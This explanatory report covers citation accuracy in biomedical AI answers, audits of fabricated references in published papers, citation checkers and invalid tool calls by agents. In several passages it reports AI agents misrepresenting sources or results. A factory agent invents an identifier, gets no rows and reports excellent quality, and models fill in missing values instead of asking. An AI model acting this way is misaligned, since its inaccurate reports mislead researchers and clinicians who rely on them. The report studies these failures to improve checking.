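DeepSeek-V4 wrote 72% of these citations, so the overall rate mostly reflects that model. The unweighted average of the three models' rates is about 30%, but it gives GLM-5.1's 97 citations as much weight as DeepSeek-V4's 3,342. GLM-5.1 also judged the other two models' citations more strictly than Opus 4.7 did and its own more leniently, though it wrote so few citations that this could be chance. Jeong also ran GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions but did not audit their citations, so the rates may not hold for the leading commercial models.

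Of the answers that contained a non-supporting citation but still passed Jeong's check for real supporting evidence, 73% also cited a paper that supported its claim. A reader who checks only one reference in such an answer could easily pick a supporting one and trust the rest.

The problem was much worse in the reference answers that Jeong had a language model write as background for the grading criteria. Nearly all the PMIDs in them were real, but about 74% of the roughly 360 citations checked did not support their claims. Opus 4.7 checked a sample and found nearly the same rate. Many benchmarks use answers written by language models as an answer key, and a key like this one would reward an agent for repeating wrong citations.

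### Why the rate depends on the judge

The 15.9% figure is the share of citations that GLM-5.1 marks as non-supporting when it reads an abstract under a particular set of instructions. Another judge or cut-off would give a different number. For about 11% of the citations, an early software fault caused the program that extracted the claims to pick up only a fragment of the reference, and the judge, given no claim to assess, returned "no support". Jeong extracted these claims again before calculating the final rates.

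The two judges differed mainly in how many citations they rated as partly rather than fully supporting. GLM-5.1 rated 46.7% as partly supporting and about 37% as fully supporting, while Opus 4.7 rated 28.1% as partly supporting and about 61% as fully supporting. Their shares of non-supporting citations were five percentage points apart. Jeong also had 25 partly supporting citations judged again under a stricter rule that rejected papers about a different population or a loosely related subject, and ten became non-supporting. From this, Jeong suggests an upper limit of about 25% for non-supporting citations, though a sample of 25 is too small for a precise estimate.

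Few failures disappeared when the judge read the whole paper, even though abstracts omit a lot of results. In a sample of 149 citations judged on the full text, 16.1% did not support the claim.

Jeong, who is not a clinician, then marked 50 citations by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and found 6 non-supporting. GLM-5.1 had flagged 18 of the same 50 and Opus 4.7 had flagged 11. Each judge had caught five of Jeong's six. Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement with Cohen's κ, which allows for agreement by chance:

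κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Jeong and GLM-5.1 agreed on 36 of the 50 citations, or 72%. Two raters who flagged 6 and 18 of the 50 at random would agree on 60.6% on average, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.114/0.394, or about 0.29. For Jeong and Opus 4.7, κ is 0.51. The two models agreed with each other much more, with a κ of 0.755 on a set of 118. The comparison is a little unfair to the human check, because Jeong chose the 50 to include many citations on which the judges had disagreed.

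Either the models are too strict, in which case the true rate is below 15.9%, or a reader without medical training accepts papers that are merely on the right topic. Jeong considers both possible and leaves the question to medical experts, who have not yet checked the sample.

Experts may also disagree about whether a paper supports a claim. Jin and colleagues asked three people with biomedical training to rate 100 pairs of claims and papers on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement. After discussing their differences, the three agreed on a final rating for each pair. Their initial ratings had matched the final one for only 54, 57 and 69 pairs. When the scale was reduced to contradiction, neutral and agreement, each person matched on between 73 and 78 pairs. The combined rating of three language models matched the experts' final rating more often, on 74 pairs with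 the five-point scale and 87 with the three-point scale. This supports using LLM judges, although Jin and colleagues had already removed pairs on which the models had no consensus, which probably made the task easier for the models.

### How often human authors make the same mistake

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature. A quotation here is any statement with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

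That is very close to Jeong's 15.9%, but the two figures count different things. The human total has three components:

- Major errors (8.0%) seriously misrepresent the source. In one case, authors made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the condition.
- Minor errors (7.8%) are small inaccuracies, such as "42 patients" for a paper that described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.
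- Secondary quotations (5.3%) cite a review, or another paper that repeats the finding, instead of the original study.

The three estimates don't add up to the total because they come from different subsets of the studies.

Major errors are the nearest equivalent of Jeong's non-supporting citations. By that comparison, the agents' rate of 10.6% to 15.9% is 1.3 to 2 times the human rate. The human studies have no equivalent of partial support, which includes a sentence that makes two claims when the source backs only one, a larger fault than a miscounted abscess. The human studies also used human raters and covered published articles instead of answers to unsolved questions. The three agents were probably worse than human authors, but the choice of judge could account for much of the gap.

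The human error rate is also uncertain. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Authors use each reference about 1.56 times on average, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations in the 22 studies that counted references instead. With these estimates, the average error rate in those studies was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the others.

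An earlier version of the analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total error rate at 25.4%. Applying the same adjustment to its 28 studies gives 17.0%, so the change in method explains the apparent improvement between the two versions. Baethge and Jergas found no trend in error rates since the 1980s.

Quotation errors also occur in the clinical guidelines that doctors use to treat patients. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on some 57,000 statements from 6,152 guidelines, and it flagged about 5% as contradicted by the paper they cited. Two people reviewed 100 of the flags and confirmed 32. In one confirmed case, a guideline stated that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial found no lasting benefit. If the sample is typical, roughly 1.5% of the statements are contradicted by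 their own source. The reviewers did not confirm about two thirds of the flags they checked, so a tool like this is useful for choosing which citations a person should read, but not for correcting guidelines automatically.

### Earlier and newer results for AI answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) introduced SourceCheckup, which uses an LLM judge to check whether web sources support the medical statements they are cited for. Doctors independently checked its verdicts. Between 50% and 90% of LLM responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

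Error rates look worse per response than per statement, because a single unsupported statement means the response is not fully supported. If each statement had a 10% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a response with ten statements would be fully supported only 35% of the time. SourceCheckup's figure of 30% per statement is therefore the better comparison with Jeong's, though it comes from an older model and covers web pages as well as papers.

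Longer searches do not necessarily prevent the problem. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Keplinger and colleagues in which OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches for several minutes before writing a report, reviewed a dermatology topic. About 95% of its references could be identified, but more than half of the statements that cited them contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation. Wong and colleagues also ran a single query of their own about cancer biomarkers, and every citation in the resulting table was accurate.

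A quotation from the source should make it easier to check whether the source supports a claim, and current models can quote accurately. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, providing relevant sections of clinical guidelines. The models had to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Software checked that the quotation was genuine, and an LLM judge then decided whether it established the claim.

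Eleven of the models supplied genuine quotations for more than 90% of their claims. The share of claims that were also fully supported ranged from 13.2% for GPT-4.1-mini to 78.3% for GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5.4 at 75.6%. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% of its claims were fully supported. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to lower the risk of pre-eclampsia, but the quotation included only the aspirin and the dose, not the week.

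This test is stricter than asking whether the source supports the claim. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the supplied guideline sections for the missing evidence, the supported share for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. So most of its partly supported claims had a basis in the guidelines, but the quotations were too short to show it. Prompting the models to support every point of a sentence helped most of them but did not close the gap.

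Two annotators, who were also authors on the paper, agreed well with the judge on a sample of 70 cases (κ = 0.86 and 0.81), far above the agreement in Jeong's spot-check. Comparing one sentence with one short quotation is probably easier than deciding whether an abstract supports a claim, which is a good reason to ask an assistant for the passage it relied on as well as the reference.

### Cases that are hard to classify

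*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) divides source checking into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. In most hard cases, a citation passes one of these checks and fails another.

**Partial support.** In an example from Jin and colleagues, a claim that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder cites a paper that covers only two of them. Med-V1 classified this as partial agreement, while the human label in the test data was neutral, and both are defensible. Zhang and colleagues call it an unsupported addition when the quotation supplied with a claim supports only part of it. This was by far the most common fault in their test. They also looked for claims that turn "should" into "must", extend a finding to a wider group of patients, or present an association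 as a cause. These exaggerations deserve more attention than their numbers suggest, because the cited paper is on the right subject and a quick look at its abstract may not reveal them. An unsupported addition may need only a longer quotation. If the source lacks the detail, the writer can split the sentence and give each part its own source.

**An animal study cited for a claim about patients.** One OpenBioRQ question asks whether treatments that act on the glymphatic system, the brain's waste-clearance pathway, could slow Alzheimer's disease. According to Jeong's grading notes, preclinical research suggests that sleep drugs such as suvorexant improve clearance, but no treatment aimed specifically at the pathway has entered trials for the disease. If an agent writes that suvorexant slows Alzheimer's disease and cites a mouse study of clearance, the citation does not support the claim, because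 the study did not measure the disease's progress or include patients. If the agent writes only that suvorexant improves glymphatic clearance, the study does support the sentence, but many readers will assume the sentence is about people unless it names the species. An LLM judge may well pass the citation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that Med-V1 does not assess study design or how widely a result applies.

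A citation for a trial's result may point to a review instead of the trial itself. If the review reports the result correctly, a judge that compares the claim with the review's text will find support. Many studies of human authors would still count an error, because the reader doesn't find the claim in its original form, the researchers who ran the trial get no credit, and secondary quotations are themselves often inaccurate. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017) keeps such indirect citations separate from errors of content, which seems better because the reader is inconvenienced but not necessarily misinformed. A systematic review is the right source for a claim about the evidence as a whole, such as the average effect across ten trials.

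When a journal **retracts a paper**, usually because of serious error or misconduct, the PubMed record remains and the abstract still contains the claim. A citation to the paper can therefore pass both steps of an audit like Jeong's, but as Baethge and Jergas point out, a correct quotation of an invalid work is still compromised. PubMed labels retracted papers, so software can easily check for them, but this has to be a separate check. Relying on the model's own knowledge would be unwise. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT about claims from retracted articles. It called them likely true, partially true or consistent with research almost two thirds of the time, and false in only 1% of cases. Other evidence may support some of those claims, and the test did not measure how often ChatGPT cites retracted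 work.

**A correct claim with the wrong source.** In the vaccine example, the efficacy figure is correct, but the cited paper does not support it. Someone who checked only the figure would miss the error. The sentence needs only a new reference. The danger is that the same agent can attach a real PMID to a false figure, and a reader who trusts the link cannot tell the two cases apart.

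## Fabricated references in published biomedical papers

A reference fabricated by a chatbot reaches the literature only if the authors, the reviewers and the journal all miss it. Two audits from May 2026 tried to count those that were published. One found 4,046 in just over three years of biomedical papers, while the other estimated 146,932 for 2025 alone. The second covered more fields, but most of the difference comes from how the two groups counted.

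### The Lancet audit

Topaz and four co-authors published the first audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a letter in The Lancet four months before the 26-model test. They examined the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, which included 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). They checked the 97.1 million references that had a usable identifier.

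CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software fetched the record behind each identifier and compared it with the printed reference. When the two disagreed, filters removed likely false alarms, and the software searched for the remaining titles in the four indexes that the group later used in the 26-model test. A title found in none of them counted as fabricated, while a real paper with the wrong identifier counted as a reference error. The audit did not check whether cited papers supported the claims they were cited for.

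The 4,046 fabricated references were in 2,810 papers. That gives two different rates, which are easy to mix up:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (21.8 per 10,000) | 51.3 (fourth quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 (36.1 per 10,000) | 56.9 |

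The second rate is higher because one paper can contain several fabricated references. The widely reported "12-fold" rise refers to this rate, which went from about 4 to 51.3 by the end of 2025. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold.

Most of the affected papers (91%) had one or two fabricated references, and 246 had three or more. In a 2025 paper about urinary diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024.

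Review articles had a 57% higher rate than other papers, at 16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000. These rates evidently count affected papers rather than fabricated references, since the whole audit averaged 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Reviews tend to have longer reference lists, which may explain part of the gap.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz's group ran the audit. Some of those papers had been out for only a few weeks, and many publishers may not have known about the problem, so the figure mainly shows that they were not checking for fabricated references.

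### Why the second audit found so many more

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for titles instead of starting from identifiers. They collected 111 million references from a 10% sample of PubMed Central and from three servers for preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review: bioRxiv (biology), arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

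The researchers' first search matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic references, and they corrected badly extracted titles. A second search left 1.54% unmatched, and a final search of Google Scholar found some of these.

Many of the remaining references were probably real works missing from the indexes, or titles that the software had misread. Such mismatches also occurred before ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues used the earlier rate of unmatched references as a baseline and attributed only the excess to AI. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. The figure of 146,932 assumes that these trends continued to the end of the year.

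The extra archives don't explain the gap between the audits. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, about twice what the Lancet audit found in more than three years. Papers in their sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% is roughly 1,390 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 27 times the Lancet audit's rate for the end of 2025.

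Identifiers probably explain much of this. The Lancet audit left out 28.5 million references that had no usable identifier, and in Seifi and Seyfi's test more than half of the fabricated references had none. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested another reason. Few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so publishers or PubMed Central probably add many of them with software that looks for the closest match. If so, the audit caught many of its fabricated references only because this software had wrongly linked them to real papers.

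The audits may also treat altered titles differently. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in Nature, reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found himself cited in a dental journal for a paper he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as Nature and had a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said a language model had suggested the reference. A title search may find no match for such a reference and add it to the excess, while the Lancet audit's filters were meant to set aside titles that had only been shortened or reworded.

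The excess could partly reflect other changes since 2022, such as more citations to sources that the indexes cover poorly. But Zhao and colleagues accepted any title with several citations in Google Scholar, so they would have missed fabricated references that other authors had copied. They consider their total a lower bound.

A third count supports the higher estimates. Nature's news team and the company Grounded AI ran more than 4,000 publications from 2025 through a checking tool, then manually examined the 100 most suspicious. Of these, 65 had at least one reference that appeared not to exist. That is about 1.6% of the full sample, or seven times the Lancet audit's share for 2025. However, the sample covered all subjects and included books and conference papers. The Lancet audit is therefore more useful for identifying probable cases than for estimating how common they are.

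### How a reference checker works

Both audits used custom software, but most reference checkers follow the same four steps:

1. The software extracts the reference list and splits each entry into title, authors, journal, year and identifier. This is much easier with structured files than with PDFs.
2. It looks up the entry in one or more indexes. For example, the free tool that Abbonato (2026) presents in *CheckIfExist* searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and returns a result within seconds.
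3. It compares the title, and often the other fields, with the closest records. If the similarity is too low, it flags the reference.
4. A person reviews the flagged references. Nature's reporters followed the link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked in the archive of the journal that was supposed to have published the paper.

A real reference can fail any of the first three steps. The software may cut a title in half, the index may not cover a regional journal, or the citing paper may abbreviate the title. Of Nature's 100 most suspicious publications, 22 had genuine references, and another 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in other languages. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends checking a reference manually when a search fails, rather than treating the failure as proof of fabrication.

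In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five citation checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from a wrong DOI to a paper that could not be found.

| Checker | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
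| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The sample is small, and some of the tools were designed for computer science papers. HalluCiteChecker, for instance, searches only computer science and preprint databases. But even the tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 28% of the valid references.

### Why false alarms matter more at scale

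Suppose a checker wrongly flags only one real reference in 10,000. Over 97.1 million references, it would still raise about 9,710 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications that the Lancet audit reported. The general formula for the share of flagged references that are really fabricated, known as precision, is

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of all references that are fabricated, *d* the share of fabricated ones that the checker catches, and *f* the share of real ones that it wrongly flags. When *π* is very small, precision depends almost entirely on *f*.

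*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured the detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* of a range of checkers, using references from machine-learning papers. The false-alarm rate ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. A program that only looked up DOIs had the lowest rate, but it caught just 21.8% of the faulty references. Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised its detection rate from 83.7% to 96.7%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 41.1% to 47.8%, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

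The best-performing system had two stages: fixed rules handled the clear cases, and a language model judged only the uncertain ones. It caught 99.0% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine ones. Kim and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit because they developed the rules alongside the test. If 0.27% of references were fabricated, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, only about 7% of the references this system flagged would be fabricated.

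This false alarm rate may be acceptable for a single journal. A paper with 51 references would produce about two false alarms, which its authors could clear up in a few minutes. But the same system would produce about 3.6 million false alarms across the references in the Lancet audit.

Topaz's group had to be far stricter. They reported a precision of 91%, so about 364 of the 4,046 references they flagged as fabricated may be real, or one false flag for every 270,000 references checked. Filters that strict probably also miss fabricated references. The group did not measure recall, the share of all fabrications that the system found. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that although the group had validated the method on 500 records, the letter gave too little detail about how the method worked.

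### AI tools, paper mills and weak checking

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that AI is involved. The rate of fabricated references in the Lancet audit was flat throughout 2023 and began to rise in mid-2024. Papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, according to the audit, but a paper drafted with ChatGPT in early 2023 could have appeared that same year, so this delay only partly explains why the rise came so late. Zhao and colleagues also found the steepest rise starting in mid-2024, and suggest that it may reflect later tools that search for and assemble citations automatically. Search makes each reference less likely to be fabricated, but the total number of fabricated references can still rise if many more authors let a model choose their references.

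Comparing papers provides better evidence. On arXiv, fields with more AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references (correlation 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. This doesn't show that AI produced any particular reference. But language models readily invent papers that fit a narrow surgical topic and credit them to real surgeons, and it is hard to see why many people would go to that trouble.

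Holzwarth and colleagues found that most biomedical papers now show signs of AI assistance. But only a small percentage appear to contain a fabricated reference, so most authors either don't take references from a model or check the ones they do take.

Paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, account for some of the cases. The Lancet audit found 11 papers in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references, on subjects ranging from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. The number of fabricated references per paper can't distinguish mills from careless individuals, because these 11 papers averaged 1.4 each, the same as the audit as a whole. The fact that 91% of affected papers had only one or two is therefore not evidence of carelessness. Mills can also use chatbots, so a single case can involve both.

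Inexperience may also contribute. In PubMed Central, last authors whose papers had excess unmatched references had 27% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers.

Journals let many of these references through. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. But Joe Shockman, chief executive of Grounded AI, told Nature that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. Both may be right, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that journals eventually published, so their figure would not include rejections over references.

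A journal's prestige is only a limited safeguard against fabricated references. The top tenth of journals by impact had the lowest rate and the bottom tenth had the highest, but the rate followed no steady trend in between.

### Spread into reviews and guidelines

In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz says that some fabricated references are now cited by other papers and appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. The announcement doesn't give the number of such cases or name a guideline whose advice changed as a result.

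The main results of a systematic review should be fairly well protected from fabricated references, because reviewers normally read every study whose results they include and couldn't obtain one that doesn't exist. A fabricated reference is more likely to affect a guideline through a less formal review. The review might cite it to support a statement about complication rates, and a guideline panel might then cite the review for that statement. Checking the guideline's references wouldn't reveal the problem, because all of them would be real.

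Copied references can also make checking harder. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. A checker that accepts any index entry as proof that a work exists would pass these references.

### What journals and preprint servers do

*Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), asks authors to verify references against PubMed or the original papers, and to be able to attest that each one supports the statement it is attached to. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, people remain responsible for anything AI contributes to a manuscript, and failure to disclose its use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. These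 rules leave the checking largely to authors.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, updated its retraction guidance in 2025. According to Library Learning Space's summary, journals should retract work that involves misrepresentation, including undisclosed use of AI, or whose review process was compromised by paper mills or citation manipulation. A paper whose author disclosed using a chatbot but missed one fabricated reference doesn't clearly fit any of these grounds.

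Publishers handle hallucinated references differently. Taylor & Francis returns manuscripts to their authors if references look suspect, and usually rejects manuscripts with more than a few. Springer Nature withdraws submissions found to contain hallucinated references, and IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool to screen submissions to all the journals it owns. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of The Lancet, told Lin Zichen (2026) of *National Business Daily* that the journal rejects papers with inappropriate hallucinated references even after initially accepting them. She added that current tools cannot reliably detect the most realistic fake references.

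arXiv has the harshest published penalty, a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), it requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's leftover comments. A section chair has to confirm each ban and authors can appeal, The Next Web reports. The high standard of proof protects authors from false alarms, but it also means that someone has to examine every case. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can do this at scale.

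Editors disagree about how to handle papers already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, argued in a commentary on the Lancet audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly because this would make other authors more careful. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the fabricated references and correct the rest. That seems fairer to readers, who would otherwise lose sound results over a faulty background citation. But it requires an editor to judge what each reference contributes, and a fabricated one may also be a sign that nobody checked the rest of the paper.

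### When a fabricated citation might be misconduct

Unlike a retraction, a finding of misconduct is made against the researcher and can end a career. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that US federal misconduct rules already cover some fabricated references. The rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and fabrication as making up data or results, so the argument depends on whether a citation can be data.

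US government guidance defines data as factual material that is "necessary to validate research findings". Most citations don't meet this definition, because they only give credit or background. A review, however, analyses the papers it cites. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a review that finds a certain side effect in five of 100 articles about a drug. If a chatbot invented those five articles, the finding rests on made-up data. The same applies to a study of publishing trends that counts nonexistent papers.

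An institution must also show that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. In 2024 the US Public Health Service defined recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Resnik and Hosseini argue that everyone now knows chatbots invent references, so a researcher who doesn't check the output is indifferent to that risk.

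They respond to the objection that this stretches a definition written in 2000 by saying that it applies existing reasoning to a new technology. They also address the worry that institutions would be overwhelmed by allegations. They say that only citations that function as data would qualify, and that they are not asking anyone to search old papers for offenders.

Recklessness is probably harder to prove than Resnik and Hosseini suggest. They acknowledge that institutions have rarely found misconduct on that basis alone, and the federal rules exclude honest error. An author who checked 80 references and missed one was careless, but hardly indifferent. The case also looks weaker in Europe, because the EU definition of research data that Resnik and Hosseini cite in support explicitly excludes scientific publications, though it might still cover a table of results that reviewers extracted from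 them.

Nobody knows how many published cases would qualify. Hosseini criticised the Lancet audit for not separating citations that function as data from less important ones, so its higher rate for reviews doesn't show how many of them would qualify. A fabricated reference in a review's introduction normally wouldn't. Numerical results from a nonexistent trial, if included in the review's analysis, would be fabricated data even on the traditional reading of the rules.

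## Tool calls that are invalid

The database queries behind an AI assistant's answer are harder to check than a paper's references, because the answer may not include them. When a query fails, the assistant may correct it, give up or answer from memory, and readers can't always tell from the answer which it did.

Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MedCTA*, tested agents on 107 questions about scans, tissue slides and other medical images. They counted a tool call as valid if it met three conditions:

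1. The tool exists.
2. The arguments fit the tool's schema.
3. Running the call returns something.

Requiring a non-empty result is a rough test, because an empty result is sometimes correct. If nobody has registered a trial of a drug, a search for one should return nothing. But an agent can't easily tell a true absence from a bad query. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent that invented the identifier of a bonding station, got no rows back and reported that the station's quality was excellent. The station had the most fault reports on the line that week. An agent that searches for variants under a wrong gene identifier could make the same mistake.

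### One gene query in four versions

Suppose a researcher asks where the LDLR gene lies in the mouse genome. The agent has an imaginary tool, `find_gene`, with a compulsory `symbol` and an optional `species` that defaults to human. It could write any of these calls:

1. `{"name": "get_gene_position", "arguments": {"symbol": "Ldlr", "species": "mouse"}}`
   The model has invented the tool, so the agent gets an error.
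2. `{"name": "find_gene", "arguments": {"species": "mouse"}}`
   The compulsory symbol is missing, so the agent gets an error again.
3. `{"name": "find_gene", "arguments": {"symbol": "Ldlr"}}`
   The call runs and returns the human gene, on chromosome 19.
4. `{"name": "find_gene", "arguments": {"symbol": "Ldlr", "species": "mouse"}}`
   The call runs and returns the mouse gene, on chromosome 9.

The call without a species meets all three of MedCTA's conditions. It would be correct if the researcher had asked about humans, so only comparing the call with the question can reveal the fault. The tool's developer could prevent the problem by making the species required, so that a call without one returns an error message instead of a wrong answer.

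### Selection errors and argument errors

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty et al., 2026) divides bad calls into selection errors and argument errors. In a selection error, the agent picks the wrong tool, invents one or omits a call it should have made. In an argument error, it picks the right tool but supplies values that are malformed, missing, wrong or fabricated. Malformed values usually cause a visible failure, but a call with wrong values often runs without one.

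*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts a value as a hallucination whenever the user neither gave nor implied it, even if it is correct. This is a sensible rule for genome data. An agent that assumes the current version of the human reference genome will usually be right, but it will look in the wrong place if the researcher's coordinates come from an older version. Asking the researcher would be safer, but *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a test in which models tended to make up missing values instead of asking for them.

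Larger models seem to make fewer argument errors. *CASCADE* (2026) reports a 35-question test of an agent that analyses gene networks. Llama 3.1 8B left out a value or gave a wrong one eight times when specifying the network, and Qwen2.5 72B never did. But Qwen2.5 72B got only three of five calls right when the question left details implicit, as in "What does MYC do?"

One bad call can also spoil those that follow. Noorain and colleagues measured this on artificial tasks in which each call used the number returned by the previous one, and whether that number was odd or even determined the next tool. They scored each model with a correct history supplied before every call, and again with the history the model had produced itself. If *p* is the share of correct calls with the correct history and *g* the share with the model's own, then

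loss = 1 − *g*/*p*.

On six-step tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had a *p* of 57.2% and a *g* of 17.9%, so it lost about 69% of its accuracy to its own earlier mistakes. Another small model, ALLaM 2 7B, lost almost the same share. Qwen3.6 27B made no mistakes in 298 calls, so stronger models may not lose accuracy this way on tasks this simple.

Most of the drop in correct calls after a mistake came from carrying a wrong number forward. The standard scoring accepts only the calls on one reference path, and a model that has left that path cannot work out the numbers it needs to get back to it. When Noorain and colleagues instead accepted any call that followed correctly from the number the model had, an earlier mistake made later calls only 15% less likely to be correct for Llama and 32% less likely for ALLaM.

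All 389 errors that models made with a correct history were selection errors. This is weak evidence about biomedical agents, because the only argument in these tasks was a number to copy from the previous step. Database queries require identifiers, species names and filters that the question may not contain.

MedCTA's tasks are more realistic, and both kinds of error were common. Across 18 models, 64.2% of runs had at least one error in the format or handling of a call. These errors were the first failure in 58.3% of failed runs, and choosing the wrong tool was the first in 41.6%. In one run, GPT-5.4 added its own interpretation of a CT scan to a tool call's arguments, which made the call invalid. It then diagnosed a clot in the lungs, although the scan showed clots in the veins of the abdomen.

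The format errors may be less frequent in commercial products. Ashraf and colleagues had the models write each tool's name and arguments as labelled text, but many current models have a built-in format for tool calls. Runs without format errors were still correct only 12.1% of the time, compared with 10.7% for all runs.

Telling the models which tool to use next helped much more. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 31.3 to 66.4 out of 100, and GPT-5.4's from 31.5 to 49.5. The models still had to write the arguments and the answer themselves, which means that much of their difficulty was in choosing tools and knowing when to continue.

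### BioTool's test of database queries

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BioTool*, focused on single queries to biomedical databases. Their dataset, published in May 2026, covers 34 tools from NCBI, UniProt (a protein database) and Ensembl (a genome database). They first generated calls from real identifiers, ran them, and kept those that returned useful data. A language model then wrote questions that each call would answer. A second model and human reviewers filtered the questions, leaving 7,040 question-call pairs. Gao and colleagues used 1,408 of these for testing and the rest for training.

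They scored what a call returned, not how it was written. Let *r* be the text returned by the model's call and *o* the text returned by the reference call. A separate language model rates how similar the two are in meaning, sim(*r*, *o*), with 1 for identical texts and 0 for a call that fails. Then

score = 100 × the average of sim(*r*, *o*),

success rate = the share of questions with sim(*r*, *o*) > 0,

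exact match = the share of questions with sim(*r*, *o*) = 1.

| Model | NCBI score | UniProt score | Ensembl score | Overall score | Success rate | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.5 | 78.7 | 72.8 | 55.4 | 64.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 87.8 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 86.2% | 7.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8 | 87.3 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 89.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.4 | 71.9 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 73.3% | 3.6% |
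| Qwen3 4B, trained on BioTool | 93.7 | 91.0 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 97.8% | 42.4% |

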